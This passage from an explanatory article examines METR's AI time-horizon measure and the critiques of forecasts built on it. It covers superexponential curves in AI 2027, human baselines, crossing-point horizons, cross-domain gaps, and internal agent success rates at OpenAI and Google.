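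Another objection was that acting coherently for 100 years would require ten times as much context (the text a model can take into account at once) as acting for ten years, and so about 100 times as much computation. A METR researcher replied that this can't be a hard limit, because people manage longer projects without a hundredfold increase in thinking. Acting coherently for that long may still require a new kind of model.

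### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 curves

Superexponential growth played a large role in the *AI 2027* forecast, which the blogger titotal criticized in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critique examined the forecast for a "superhuman coder", which titotal described as an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's time horizons. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the critique concerned the unjustified shape of the superexponential curve. The response's writer had earlier run the forecasters' code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

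One reason for suspicion is that the formula D/(1 − r) doesn't contain the starting horizon. With a threshold of 4,000 hours, a first doubling of four months and an r of 0.9, a curve that starts at four hours reaches the threshold in 26 months. A curve that starts at 15 milliseconds, about a millionth as long, takes only a year more. On an exponential trend, the shorter start would add more than six and a half years. A superexponential forecast can therefore give nearly the same date whether today's AI systems can do four hours of programming or barely anything.

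A critic tried starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours in the *AI 2027* simulation. One of the forecasters admitted that the simulation's behaviour was probably wrong, and said they would have thought strong acceleration much less likely if horizons had been shorter. They had in effect chosen the curve to suit the current horizon. This is a fair defence of their date, but it means the date came largely from their judgement about how close AI already was to the bend in the curve.

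Running the curve backwards from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with r at 0.9, provides a rough check. If the next doubling takes four months, the curve puts a two-second horizon in late 2015, more than three years before GPT-2 reached that level. If the next doubling takes 88.6 days, METR's rate since 2024, the curve puts it in mid-2018, only about half a year before GPT-2. This second version also reaches an infinite horizon in spring 2028. But an exponential that sped up once, around 2024, would fit the past about as well.

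The accelerating curve and an exponential with the same initial doubling time are hard to distinguish with new measurements. Their values for March 2026 differ by only a few per cent. By November 2026 they differ by almost a factor of two, but both are above 90 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but disagreed with most of the criticisms. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's settings. The forecasters called the change substantial but still considered a model combined with intuition better than intuition alone. They compared their work to war games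 about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people without predicting events precisely.

A delay of more than two years is large for a forecast that had put the event about two years away. The corrected model still included superexponential growth, so the delay doesn't refute it. The forecasters also accepted that they should have explained their "exponential" option better. Even under that option, horizons grew superexponentially once AI began to speed up AI research. Someone can therefore set aside the infinite-horizon argument and still expect superexponential growth.

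### The doubling-difficulty parameter

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's next model, turned the disputed assumption into a single adjustable number. This "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If the factor is below 1, doublings get easier and growth is superexponential. At 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it is slower than exponential. The factor applies to the amount of AI progress needed for a doubling, whereas r applies to the number of months, so the two match only if progress continues at a steady pace.

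Thomas Kwa of METR accepts that there is a "good argument" for an infinite horizon, but warns that the data provide little evidence about how sharply growth will accelerate. In his METR note on the measure's limitations, he writes that this factor alone can move the model's predicted date for the first automated coder, an AI system that fully automates coding, from 2028 to 2050. That 22-year range is more than three times the 6.5 years between the dates when METR's slower trend reaches a one-month threshold and a lifetime threshold.

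Small changes to the factor have large effects. Using the model's default settings, a LessWrong user found that raising the factor from 0.92 to 1 delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match a 2027 scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 delayed the arrival from December 2027 to November 2034. The shift was smaller in the second case because other assumptions already made progress fast.

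Kwa then built a forecast that avoids the problem by not using time horizons. The model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It starts from estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient and the share of AI research that AI can already do. Kwa deliberately left out superexponential horizon growth and still got a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

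An early date therefore doesn't require an infinite horizon, though Kwa's result depends on inputs he called educated guesses. One commenter thought the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 was implausibly high, and doubted that measuring how much AI speeds up researchers would narrow the range of dates better than time horizons do.

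## Measuring humans on the same scale as AI systems

METR didn't choose a 50% success rate because people succeed half the time, so it isn't necessarily a neutral point at which to compare people with machines. When Kwa and colleagues applied their calculation for AI models to their own human testers, the testers had a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half. OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon, at 110 minutes. If an hour and a half is the human value on METR's scale, AI reached it in spring 2025, about four years before the same paper's central estimate of when AI will reach a one-month horizon.

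METR thinks the figure is much too low.

### Why METR discounts the failures

The testers nearly always succeeded at tasks of under a minute, in 236 of 249 attempts. On the longer tasks they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. (An appendix to the paper counts about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%, so even the overall rate is uncertain.)

Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours, since they paid people for up to eight hours per task. They attributed much of the shortfall to the payment scheme. Testers earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others, so someone stuck on a hard task could make more money by guessing, or by giving up and moving to an easier one. Some testers lacked the expertise for a task. Others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they got bored or were interrupted. A METR researcher later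 explained that the team wanted successful runs to time and hadn't really been trying to measure how often people succeed.

The time limit probably also lowered human success on the longest tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR effectively cut most testers off at eight hours. Under that limit, a person could complete a task rated at 16 hours only by finishing it in half the rated time.

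The seven RE-Bench problems have a different flaw. METR set the pass mark for each at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. Roughly half of any group will score below the group's average, so the human success rate on these problems would be near 50% no matter how skilled the participants were.

These are good reasons to think that an hour and a half is too low, but they aren't enough to produce a better estimate. Kwa and colleagues also accept that some of the failures may reflect real difficulty, for example when a task requires a lucky guess. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes some use of the failures by rating a task as longer when fewer people succeed at it. This improves the estimates of task length but doesn't show how often properly motivated people would succeed.

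Human performance can also be defined in ways other than an average over testers. METR checked that every task in its original suite was possible by having at least one person complete it, sometimes a member of its own staff. If a task counts as solved when anyone solves it, people therefore score 100% at every task length, as they do on ARC-AGI-2. An employer who can choose the right specialist for each job gets performance somewhere between the average and 100%.

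The payment scheme may not fully explain why human success falls more slowly with task length than AI success does. Zhao reports that the Weibull curves fitted by Hamilton (2026) had a shape parameter of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A lower shape parameter means a slower decline on long tasks. On these curves, people would complete about 14% of tasks 16 times as long as their 50% horizon, while a model would complete less than 3% at 16 times its own. An AI system can therefore have a longer 50% horizon than people and still do worse on long tasks.

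### Finding where the two curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes calculating a human-relative horizon from METR's data by comparing AI's success rate at each task length with the human success rate instead of a fixed rate. Its author had shared a draft of the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland the year before, and Kokotajlo afterwards published a similar proposal based on the point where the AI and human success curves cross.

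The post writes METR's logistic fit in a slightly different form, in which p and σ keep their meanings, and applies it to both people and AI systems:

p = σ(α + β log2 d)

- d is the length of the task in minutes of human time.
- α is the intercept, which sets the success rate on a one-minute task.
- β is the slope, which sets how much the success rate changes each time the task length doubles. It is negative here, because success falls as tasks get longer.

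The two curves cross at the length H where both give the same probability, so that α_AI + β_AI log2 H = α_human + β_human log2 H. Solving for H gives:

log2 H = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_human − β_AI)

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, α is 4.1 and β is −0.58, compared with 2.55 and −0.39 for METR's human baseline. GPT-5's lead is 1.55 on one-minute tasks and shrinks by 0.19 each time task length doubles, so it disappears after about eight doublings. The rounded values give 286 minutes, and the post's unrounded values give 269, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseline on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. Its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, and the baseline's is 98.

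The denominator is the rate at which the AI system loses its lead as tasks get longer. If the two slopes are equal and the AI system has the higher intercept, people never catch up at any length, so H is infinite. With equal slopes and a lower intercept, the AI system would be behind at every length. Unlike a fixed 50% horizon, the human-relative horizon can be infinite even when AI success falls with task length, as long as it falls no faster than human success.

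The author's main argument is that nobody knows how hard METR's tasks would be if the suite included ones that take weeks or months. Those tasks might resemble proving a difficult theorem, at which most people would fail. They might just as well be the series of fairly routine steps that people tend to picture, which a competent programmer would usually finish. A forecaster who requires AI to succeed half the time at tasks of the harder kind may be asking for more than people can do.

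The post illustrates this by extending the human curve to one month, where it gives a success rate of about 3%. That figure fits a calendar month, about 43,800 minutes. If a month is instead 167 working hours, as METR counts it, the same curve gives about 7%. The correction doesn't weaken the argument, since 7% is still far below 50%. But both figures extend the curve well past the tasks that people attempted, to lengths for which there is no data, and they still reflect the effects of the payment scheme and the eight-hour limit.

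Comparing success rates directly is also less sensitive to errors that affect all task lengths equally. If METR rated every task at twice its true length, every fixed horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the same AI systems would still beat the same people on the same tasks. The crossing would be at the wrong number of minutes, but an AI system that was ahead at every length would still be ahead.

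### A doubling every 1.9 months

The post finds that the human-relative horizon has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. On an exponential trend, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030. If the month here is also a calendar month, as the late date for the 50% horizon suggests, using a month of working hours instead would bring the dates forward to about August 2026 and September 2029.

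Both measures come from the same fitted curves, so the faster growth isn't evidence that AI was improving faster than METR thought. As the AI slope approaches the human one, the denominator in the formula gets smaller, so each further improvement lengthens the horizon by more. The author therefore expects a hyperbola to fit better than an exponential. A statistical comparison that penalises the hyperbola for its extra parameter gives it 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon, but only 45% for the 50% horizon. The author leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and warns that this result depends heavily on which models are included.

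This prediction assumes that the slope changes steadily, which has less support. The slopes are noisy, and extending their trend directly would give a match with humans around 2029, not in 2026. A commenter listed 12 OpenAI models' ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which rise as the slope flattens. The ratios fluctuated between 3.5 and 6.8 with no obvious trend. The author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models still found a statistically significant trend, but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only after adding one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

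### From 444 billion minutes to 36

METR published its results for Opus 4.5 when the author had nearly finished the analysis. The model's slope was −0.40, and the human slope was −0.38 (rounded to −0.39 elsewhere in the post). Because the slopes are so close, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released the same month, had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes.

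The author cautions against taking the 444 billion minutes literally. At that length, both curves predict about four successes in a million attempts. The number is also extremely sensitive to the gap between the curves' slopes. With the same intercepts, a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.02 would reduce the horizon to roughly a century. A gap of 0.04 would reduce it to a little over a year, and 0.05 to about a month.

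The author also tried a stronger human baseline. On METR's curve, humans have a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. Raising this rate to 50% while keeping the intercept fixed flattens the human curve and reduces the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. It also reverses the order of the two models, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 39.4 minutes against the stronger baseline.

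The success rates change far less. The rates in the table are calculated from the post's curves. For Opus 4.5, the calculation uses the curve that produces both of the model's crossing points.

| Task length | METR's human baseline | Stronger baseline | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 63% | 38% | 53% |
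| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| 167 hours | 7% | 30% | 3% | 11% |

Opus 4.5 has a clear but modest lead over METR's baseline at every task length in the table. Against the stronger baseline, it is slightly ahead at 15 minutes, slightly behind at an hour and well behind at 16 hours. The percentages are enough to show this, so the horizon of 844,000 years is not needed.

A model can also lengthen its human-relative horizon by doing worse on short tasks. A model with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5 but the steeper slope of GPT-5 would complete 79% of one-hour tasks instead of 71%, and 27% of 16-hour tasks instead of 33%. Most users would probably find the two about equally useful, and many would prefer the steeper one for everyday work. But its human-relative horizon would be only about 40 hours, much shorter than that of Opus 4.5. The author acknowledges that Opus 4.5 has such a long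 human-relative horizon mostly because its slope is flat, and that its intercept was a little worse than those of earlier models.

The author defends the measure by arguing that even poor human data are a better guide to human level than a success rate with no known connection to people. This is a persuasive reason to report human success rates next to AI ones, but a less persuasive reason to extrapolate to the point where the curves cross. That point depends most on human performance at long tasks, where METR's data are weakest.

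### The projected dates

The post uses its hyperbolic trend to project when AI would overtake people at every task length, under each of three assumptions about how often people succeed at 16-hour tasks.

| Human success at 16 hours | Projected date | What METR has measured |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's baseline) | 2 September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was ahead at every practical length |
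| 50% | 28 December 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 | The best public models had an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half in May 2026 |

On the fitted curves, AI passed the first baseline about nine months early. Later models have extended the lead, since METR's figure for Mythos Preview implies that it completes at least half of 16-hour tasks, against 22% for the testers. By late 2025, AI had become more reliable than people who could abandon a hard task and had a financial reason to do so, but this doesn't mean it had become as good as professional programmers.

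Mythos Preview seems to have matched the second baseline at 16 hours by spring 2026. Whether it is ahead on longer tasks is unknown, because METR can't yet measure reliably beyond that length. To match the third baseline at 16 hours, the best 80% horizon would have to double about 3.4 times from its May 2026 level. That would happen by March 2027, close to the post's date, at METR's doubling rate since 2024, or by March 2028 at the rate since 2019.

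The human value on METR's scale is even less certain than these dates. Under the three assumptions, the human 50% horizon is 98 minutes, 16 hours and about 57,000 hours (nearly 30 working years). Different guesses about how often people succeed at a two-day task therefore produce human horizons that span almost the whole range of thresholds forecasters have proposed, from less than a day to most of a career.

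Researchers could measure how often humans succeed at 16-hour tasks. With a hundred attempts, they could estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 22%, 50% and 80% apart. This would cost about $230,000 at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an engineer's time, plus the cost of keeping people from giving up. The larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026 added little evidence about this rate because so few of its long tasks have measured human times.

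### Contractors and maintainers

Even with better incentives, researchers would still have to decide which people to test. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment using a handful of outstanding issues from one of METR's own software projects. They recorded how long the project's maintainers took to fix the issues, and gave the same issues to contractors like those METR had timed on its other tasks. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would any proposed change to the code.

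| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Contractors took roughly five to 18 times as long as maintainers, and on issue 8 their result still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The issue's description was a single sentence saying that one of the project's statistical procedures "does not reweight runs". Contractors had to work out where to find the procedure and what the weights should be, which a maintainer would already know. Some also had to look up the project's tools.

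The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed it in all 30 attempts. The models generally knew the tools better than the contractors did but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

METR's results page therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. If the ratios from this experiment held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to seven to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work, and a month of work by METR's contractors would correspond to nine to 33 hours of a maintainer's work. A forecaster who wanted AI to handle a full month of maintainers' work would need to add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take another 15 to 27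 months at the slower rate or seven to 12 months at the faster one.

These ratios probably overstate the difference for long projects. Suppose a contractor needs an hour to learn their way around the code and then works as fast as a maintainer. A five-minute fix takes the contractor 65 minutes, or 13 times as long, but a 40-hour project takes only 41 hours. The lowest ratio in the experiment came from the longest issue a contractor attempted, which fits this explanation, but four comparisons are far too few to confirm it. Some context, such as why a team rejected a design three years ago, may also take much longer than an hour to learn.

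METR's scale combines results from different kinds of people. Its own employees provided the times for tasks of under a minute, excluding time spent on the general instructions. Contractors provided the times for longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings, they found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On RE-Bench, people could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that models had to match.

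Kwa and colleagues believe their testers were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make tasks look shorter than they are for most professionals. The testers' lack of context has the opposite effect. In a definition of AGI, "skilled humans" could mean either talented strangers to a project or ordinary employees who have worked on it for years. The employees may be more than ten times as fast as the strangers on five-minute fixes.

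## Whether a long time horizon in software means general ability

The contractors and maintainers in METR's experiment were all programmers, so a forecaster who had settled how long a task people can do, and which people to use for comparison, could still only predict when AI would reach human level in software. METR says on its results page that a two-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do all intellectual work that takes a newcomer two hours. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

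### Shorter horizons outside software

In 2025 METR applied its method to other kinds of work. Time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those in visual computer use, where a model operates a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. At that ratio, Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute software horizon would correspond to three to eight minutes of visual computer use.

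Kwa also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A system that can't make coffee could still be an AGI under any definition that covers only intellectual work. Poor visual computer use is harder to dismiss, because so much office work happens on a screen.

Some domains don't require as long a time horizon as software, though. Any barista can make a cup of coffee in minutes, so a coffee-making machine never needs a month-long horizon. A clerk who copies figures between programs may never have a task longer than an afternoon. It is fairer to compare an AI's horizon in a domain with the length of that domain's tasks.

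Even by that standard, models were behind in 2025. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Anson Ho, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, cites OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI system completed just over 40%, when software horizons had reached one to two hours. Ho expected AI scores to pass 85% by the end of that year, so he didn't think the weakness would last.

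Ho also cites an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Applying METR's method to chess in the early 1990s would have given computers a horizon of hours or days, though this estimate depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time. Those programs could only play chess, although some researchers had thought that solving chess would bring them close to AGI. Software is a much broader sample of intellectual work than chess, and the models that write code can also do mathematics and answer law exam questions. But the example does show that a system can have a long horizon in one domain and no ability in others.

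### Freelance jobs whose price predicted nothing

Kwa's note includes a finding that fits poorly with METR's method, even within software. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer test from paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours an engineer needs for it, so models should fail more often at the expensive ones. OpenAI found no such correlation, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

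If price tracks working time, models' success on these jobs hardly depends on length. METR's method would then give no usable horizon, just as it would give none for a programmer who does equally well on tasks of every length. But clients may also pay more because a job is urgent or unpleasant, and then the weak link between price and success would not count against METR's method. Researchers could test whether price tracks working time by timing engineers on a sample of the jobs.

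### Why hour-long horizons haven't automated hour-long work

Ho asks why, if AI systems could do hour-long tasks, they hadn't automated most of the work that takes people an hour or less. People still write emails, for instance, though most take far less than an hour. Ho doubts that people are simply neglecting the tools, but he calls his evidence weak. In a 2025 survey, 27% of respondents said they had never deliberately used AI at work, and 58% of that group said the tools weren't helpful, required or used in their jobs.

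Part of his answer is that domains differ. By some measures, remote work makes up only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy, and software makes up an even smaller share.

Reliability also matters, because many jobs need a success rate of 95% or more. On METR's curve with a β of 1, raising the required rate from 50% to 99% shortens the horizon by a factor of 99, so an hour becomes 36 seconds. Ho says he doesn't know the right rate for most work. METR warns in its note that nobody can fit a 99% horizon with the present tasks. Doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Human workers don't reach 99% on hour-long tasks either, so for many jobs this standard would be stricter than the one employers apply to people.

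Ho's remaining reason is that AI systems can lack the context a task requires. He went through emails he had received, such as one about a possible job and another following up an earlier conversation. To write them, an AI system would have needed to know what people had said in person and what the sender wanted. Giving a system access to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation in an office would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to get used to being recorded.

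A longer time horizon would do little to make up for missing context. A brilliant new employee who couldn't open the company's files or talk to colleagues would get little done too. The slow pace of automation is therefore only weak evidence that models lack ability, but it is a good reason not to infer a date for automation directly from METR's chart. Ho accepts that METR found exponential improvement on software tasks and rejects only the claim that AI can do most of what people can do in an hour.

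### Tidy tasks, automatic scoring and the 50% bar

Newman objects in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that METR's tasks are isolated projects. He notes that they involve no colleagues, and he doubts that any require searching a large company's internal network for something the instructions left out. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear which task needs doing, and the goal may change along the way.

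Automatic scoring is a separate limitation, since a self-contained task such as writing a short story may still need a person to judge the result. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models did worse where success depended on judgement, which suggests that leaving out such tasks matters.

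Witkin also argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, where he says no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That can't be true of messy tasks at every length, because Kwa and colleagues found that success on those shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points, and so reached at least 40%. The 30% figure must come from longer tasks, either alone or averaged with the short ones. It also covers only models up to spring 2025 and doesn't show how fast success was rising.

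Witkin's point about leaked answers is stronger. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He matched 35 of the 46 families of related tasks that METR used. Of those 35, 11 contained tasks with public solutions, and in another 10 the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would make the measured horizons too long, and would make the trend too steep if newer models had memorised more. METR could check this by fitting separate trends to the public and private tasks.

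METR's choice of tasks may introduce another bias. Kwa writes that he and his colleagues, like most people who design such tests, mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. The tests therefore probably leave out work that models seem to have no hope of doing in the next decade. A trend fitted to the chosen tasks could rise quickly even if models made no progress on the work left out.

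In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success rate. He was responding to alarm in May 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had nearly run out of hard enough tasks. Marcus pointed out that this was true only at 50% and that the existing tasks would suffice if METR required 80% or 95%. He added that nobody has data at 95% or 99% from which to draw a trend.

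A 50% success rate is more useful when someone checks the work. One reader of Marcus's essay noted that a programmer who reviews everything can keep the good half of a model's output and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't. Kwa similarly writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. He adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

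Marcus doubts for a different reason that progress on software tasks will carry over to other work. He attributes much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models, such as programs that run code or verify answers. These help most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. They would help less with his example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. He predicted that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the online jobs in a test called the Remote Labor Index.

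### If every domain improves at the same rate

Forecasters can accept most of these criticisms and still defend the trend. If horizons in other domains double as fast as those in software, a domain 40 times behind is 5.3 doublings behind, and one 100 times behind is 6.6 doublings behind. Either would lag software by only about two years.

| Doubling time in both domains | Delay for a 40-fold gap | Delay for a 100-fold gap |
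|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 15 months | 19 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 196.5 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 34 months | 43 months |

The same reasoning works for reliability, as long as the curve keeps its shape. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% adds 6.6 doublings when β is 1. The two delays add up because they have different causes. A forecaster who wanted 99% success in a domain 40 to 100 times behind software would have to wait 12 to 13 doublings, or about four to four and a half years if each doubling takes four months. This is a serious delay, but AGI would still arrive in the early 2030s if software reached the chosen threshold in 2027 or 2028.

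There is evidence for equal rates of improvement. METR reports similar exponential trends in the other domains it studied. Within its original tasks, success rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. Some glaring weaknesses have also disappeared quickly. In spring 2025, Newman cited the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles as an example of something people could do in minutes and models could almost never do. Less than a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above the human average on them.

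However, the evidence comes from work that researchers could turn into tests, and even METR's messiest tasks were tidy compared with writing a research paper. Kwa also reported less uniform early results in a comment on Ho's essay, with both the time horizons and their rates of improvement varying significantly between domains. When another reader suggested that AI would improve more slowly on work closer to economic output, Kwa predicted that such work would be harder by a constant factor but improve at a similar rate. Newman had compared AI abilities to manufactured goods, which get cheaper at predictable rates as production grows, though the rate is slower for wind turbines than for transistors.

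Even a moderate difference in growth rates can invalidate the forecasters' reply. Suppose the time horizon in software is five doublings from its threshold and doubles every four months, while the horizon in another domain has the same threshold, starts 64 times shorter and doubles every eight months. Software reaches the threshold after 20 months. By then the other domain's horizon is about 360 times shorter than software's, and it reaches the threshold after 88 months instead of the 44 it would have needed at software's rate. AGI requires the ability to do essentially all intellectual work, so its date depends on the last domain to reach its threshold, which may be one that nobody has measured.

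### What OpenAI and Google recorded

Records from inside AI companies can be used to test whether agents succeed as often on real work as on benchmark tasks of the same length. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time at research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that benchmark extrapolations give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

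Those multiples compare real tasks with extrapolated time horizons, which METR did not measure. Naam estimated the horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Mythos Preview in early 2026. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, and newer models would probably do better on METR's tasks.

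OpenAI and METR also measured different things. OpenAI described its methods in September 2026, before revising them for the November update.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's September figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set of self-contained tasks | Whatever researchers gave their coding agents |
| Human time | Measured for many tasks, estimated for most of the longest | Estimated |
| Judging success | Automatic scoring | An AI classifier, leaving out uncertain outcomes |
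| Human help | None | At least one intervention in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks |

Differences in the estimates of human time could explain much of the gap. METR's times come largely from people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on short fixes. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, that familiarity alone could produce a 15-fold gap. Naam acknowledges that experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but says his gaps are much larger.

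Other differences make OpenAI's figures look too favourable. Researchers probably don't give agents tasks they expect them to fail. The classifier also needs a clear outcome, so it leaves out some of the work that is hardest to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

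Success varied widely with the kind of work. In the November update, OpenAI reported that agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run and serve finished models. According to TechRadar, success from August to October was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. All this work takes place within one AI company and covers a far narrower range than essentially all intellectual work.

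Such variety can make an 80% horizon very short even if longer tasks are no harder for agents. Suppose that at every task length, agents always complete 70% of tasks and never complete the other 30%. They would have an infinite 50% horizon and an 80% horizon of zero. Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes may therefore partly reflect kinds of work that agents do badly at any length. Those weaknesses would still count against general ability, but a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily fix them.

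The growth rate matters more to the forecasters' reply than the size of the gap. OpenAI's success rates imply a five-month doubling time for the 50% horizon, and at that rate closing a 33-fold gap on real tasks would take about two years. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, with an implied doubling time of nearly two years, so closing the same gap would take about ten years. Naam relies on the slow growth at 80%, but a forecaster could just as fairly cite the growth at 50%, which is only a little slower than one doubling every four months. The 80% figure is also less reliable than the 50% figure.

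The tasks also changed during those months. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. If the tasks became harder in ways that the time estimates missed, agents improved faster than their success rates indicate. The success rates could also overstate the improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

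Google's data can't settle the matter because, according to Naam, its chart covers only one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its latest leading model, finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development while people remain involved, but it finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of that work.

METR reached a different conclusion at Anthropic, where the pace of model improvement had nearly doubled. It attributed most of the increase to AI itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up the development of its successors.) Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending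 and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right about the cause, AI could speed up progress on an index of benchmark scores and still fail at much of the work researchers give it.

A company could answer the question about growth rates much more directly. It would need to save a few hundred real requests of every kind, time its own researchers on a sample of them, and give the same requests to each new model. People would also have to grade the results that a computer can't.

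## Forecasts that model the causes of progress and leave the threshold uncertain

Better records of past growth would not give a forecaster a reason to expect the curve to continue, because a line can fit every past measurement without explaining why the next one should fall on it. Forecasters usually reply that trends like this have often held. The AI Futures Project, which critics accuse of extending straight lines on graphs, calls such a line "a great place for a forecast to start".

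People who list long-lived trends are choosing from the ones that survived, so a fairer test is a trend published before the later results came in, such as METR's. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days predicts about 230 minutes for November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured that model at 289 minutes on its old suite. For March 2026 the trend predicts about five and a half hours, and METR measured at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. Growth continued, but faster than predicted. METR had suspected since early 2025 that growth was speeding up, though *METR Time Horizons* calls that first estimate "pretty speculative" because only six data points supported it. A forecaster could not have determined from the chart which rate would last.

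### Two guesses from 2023

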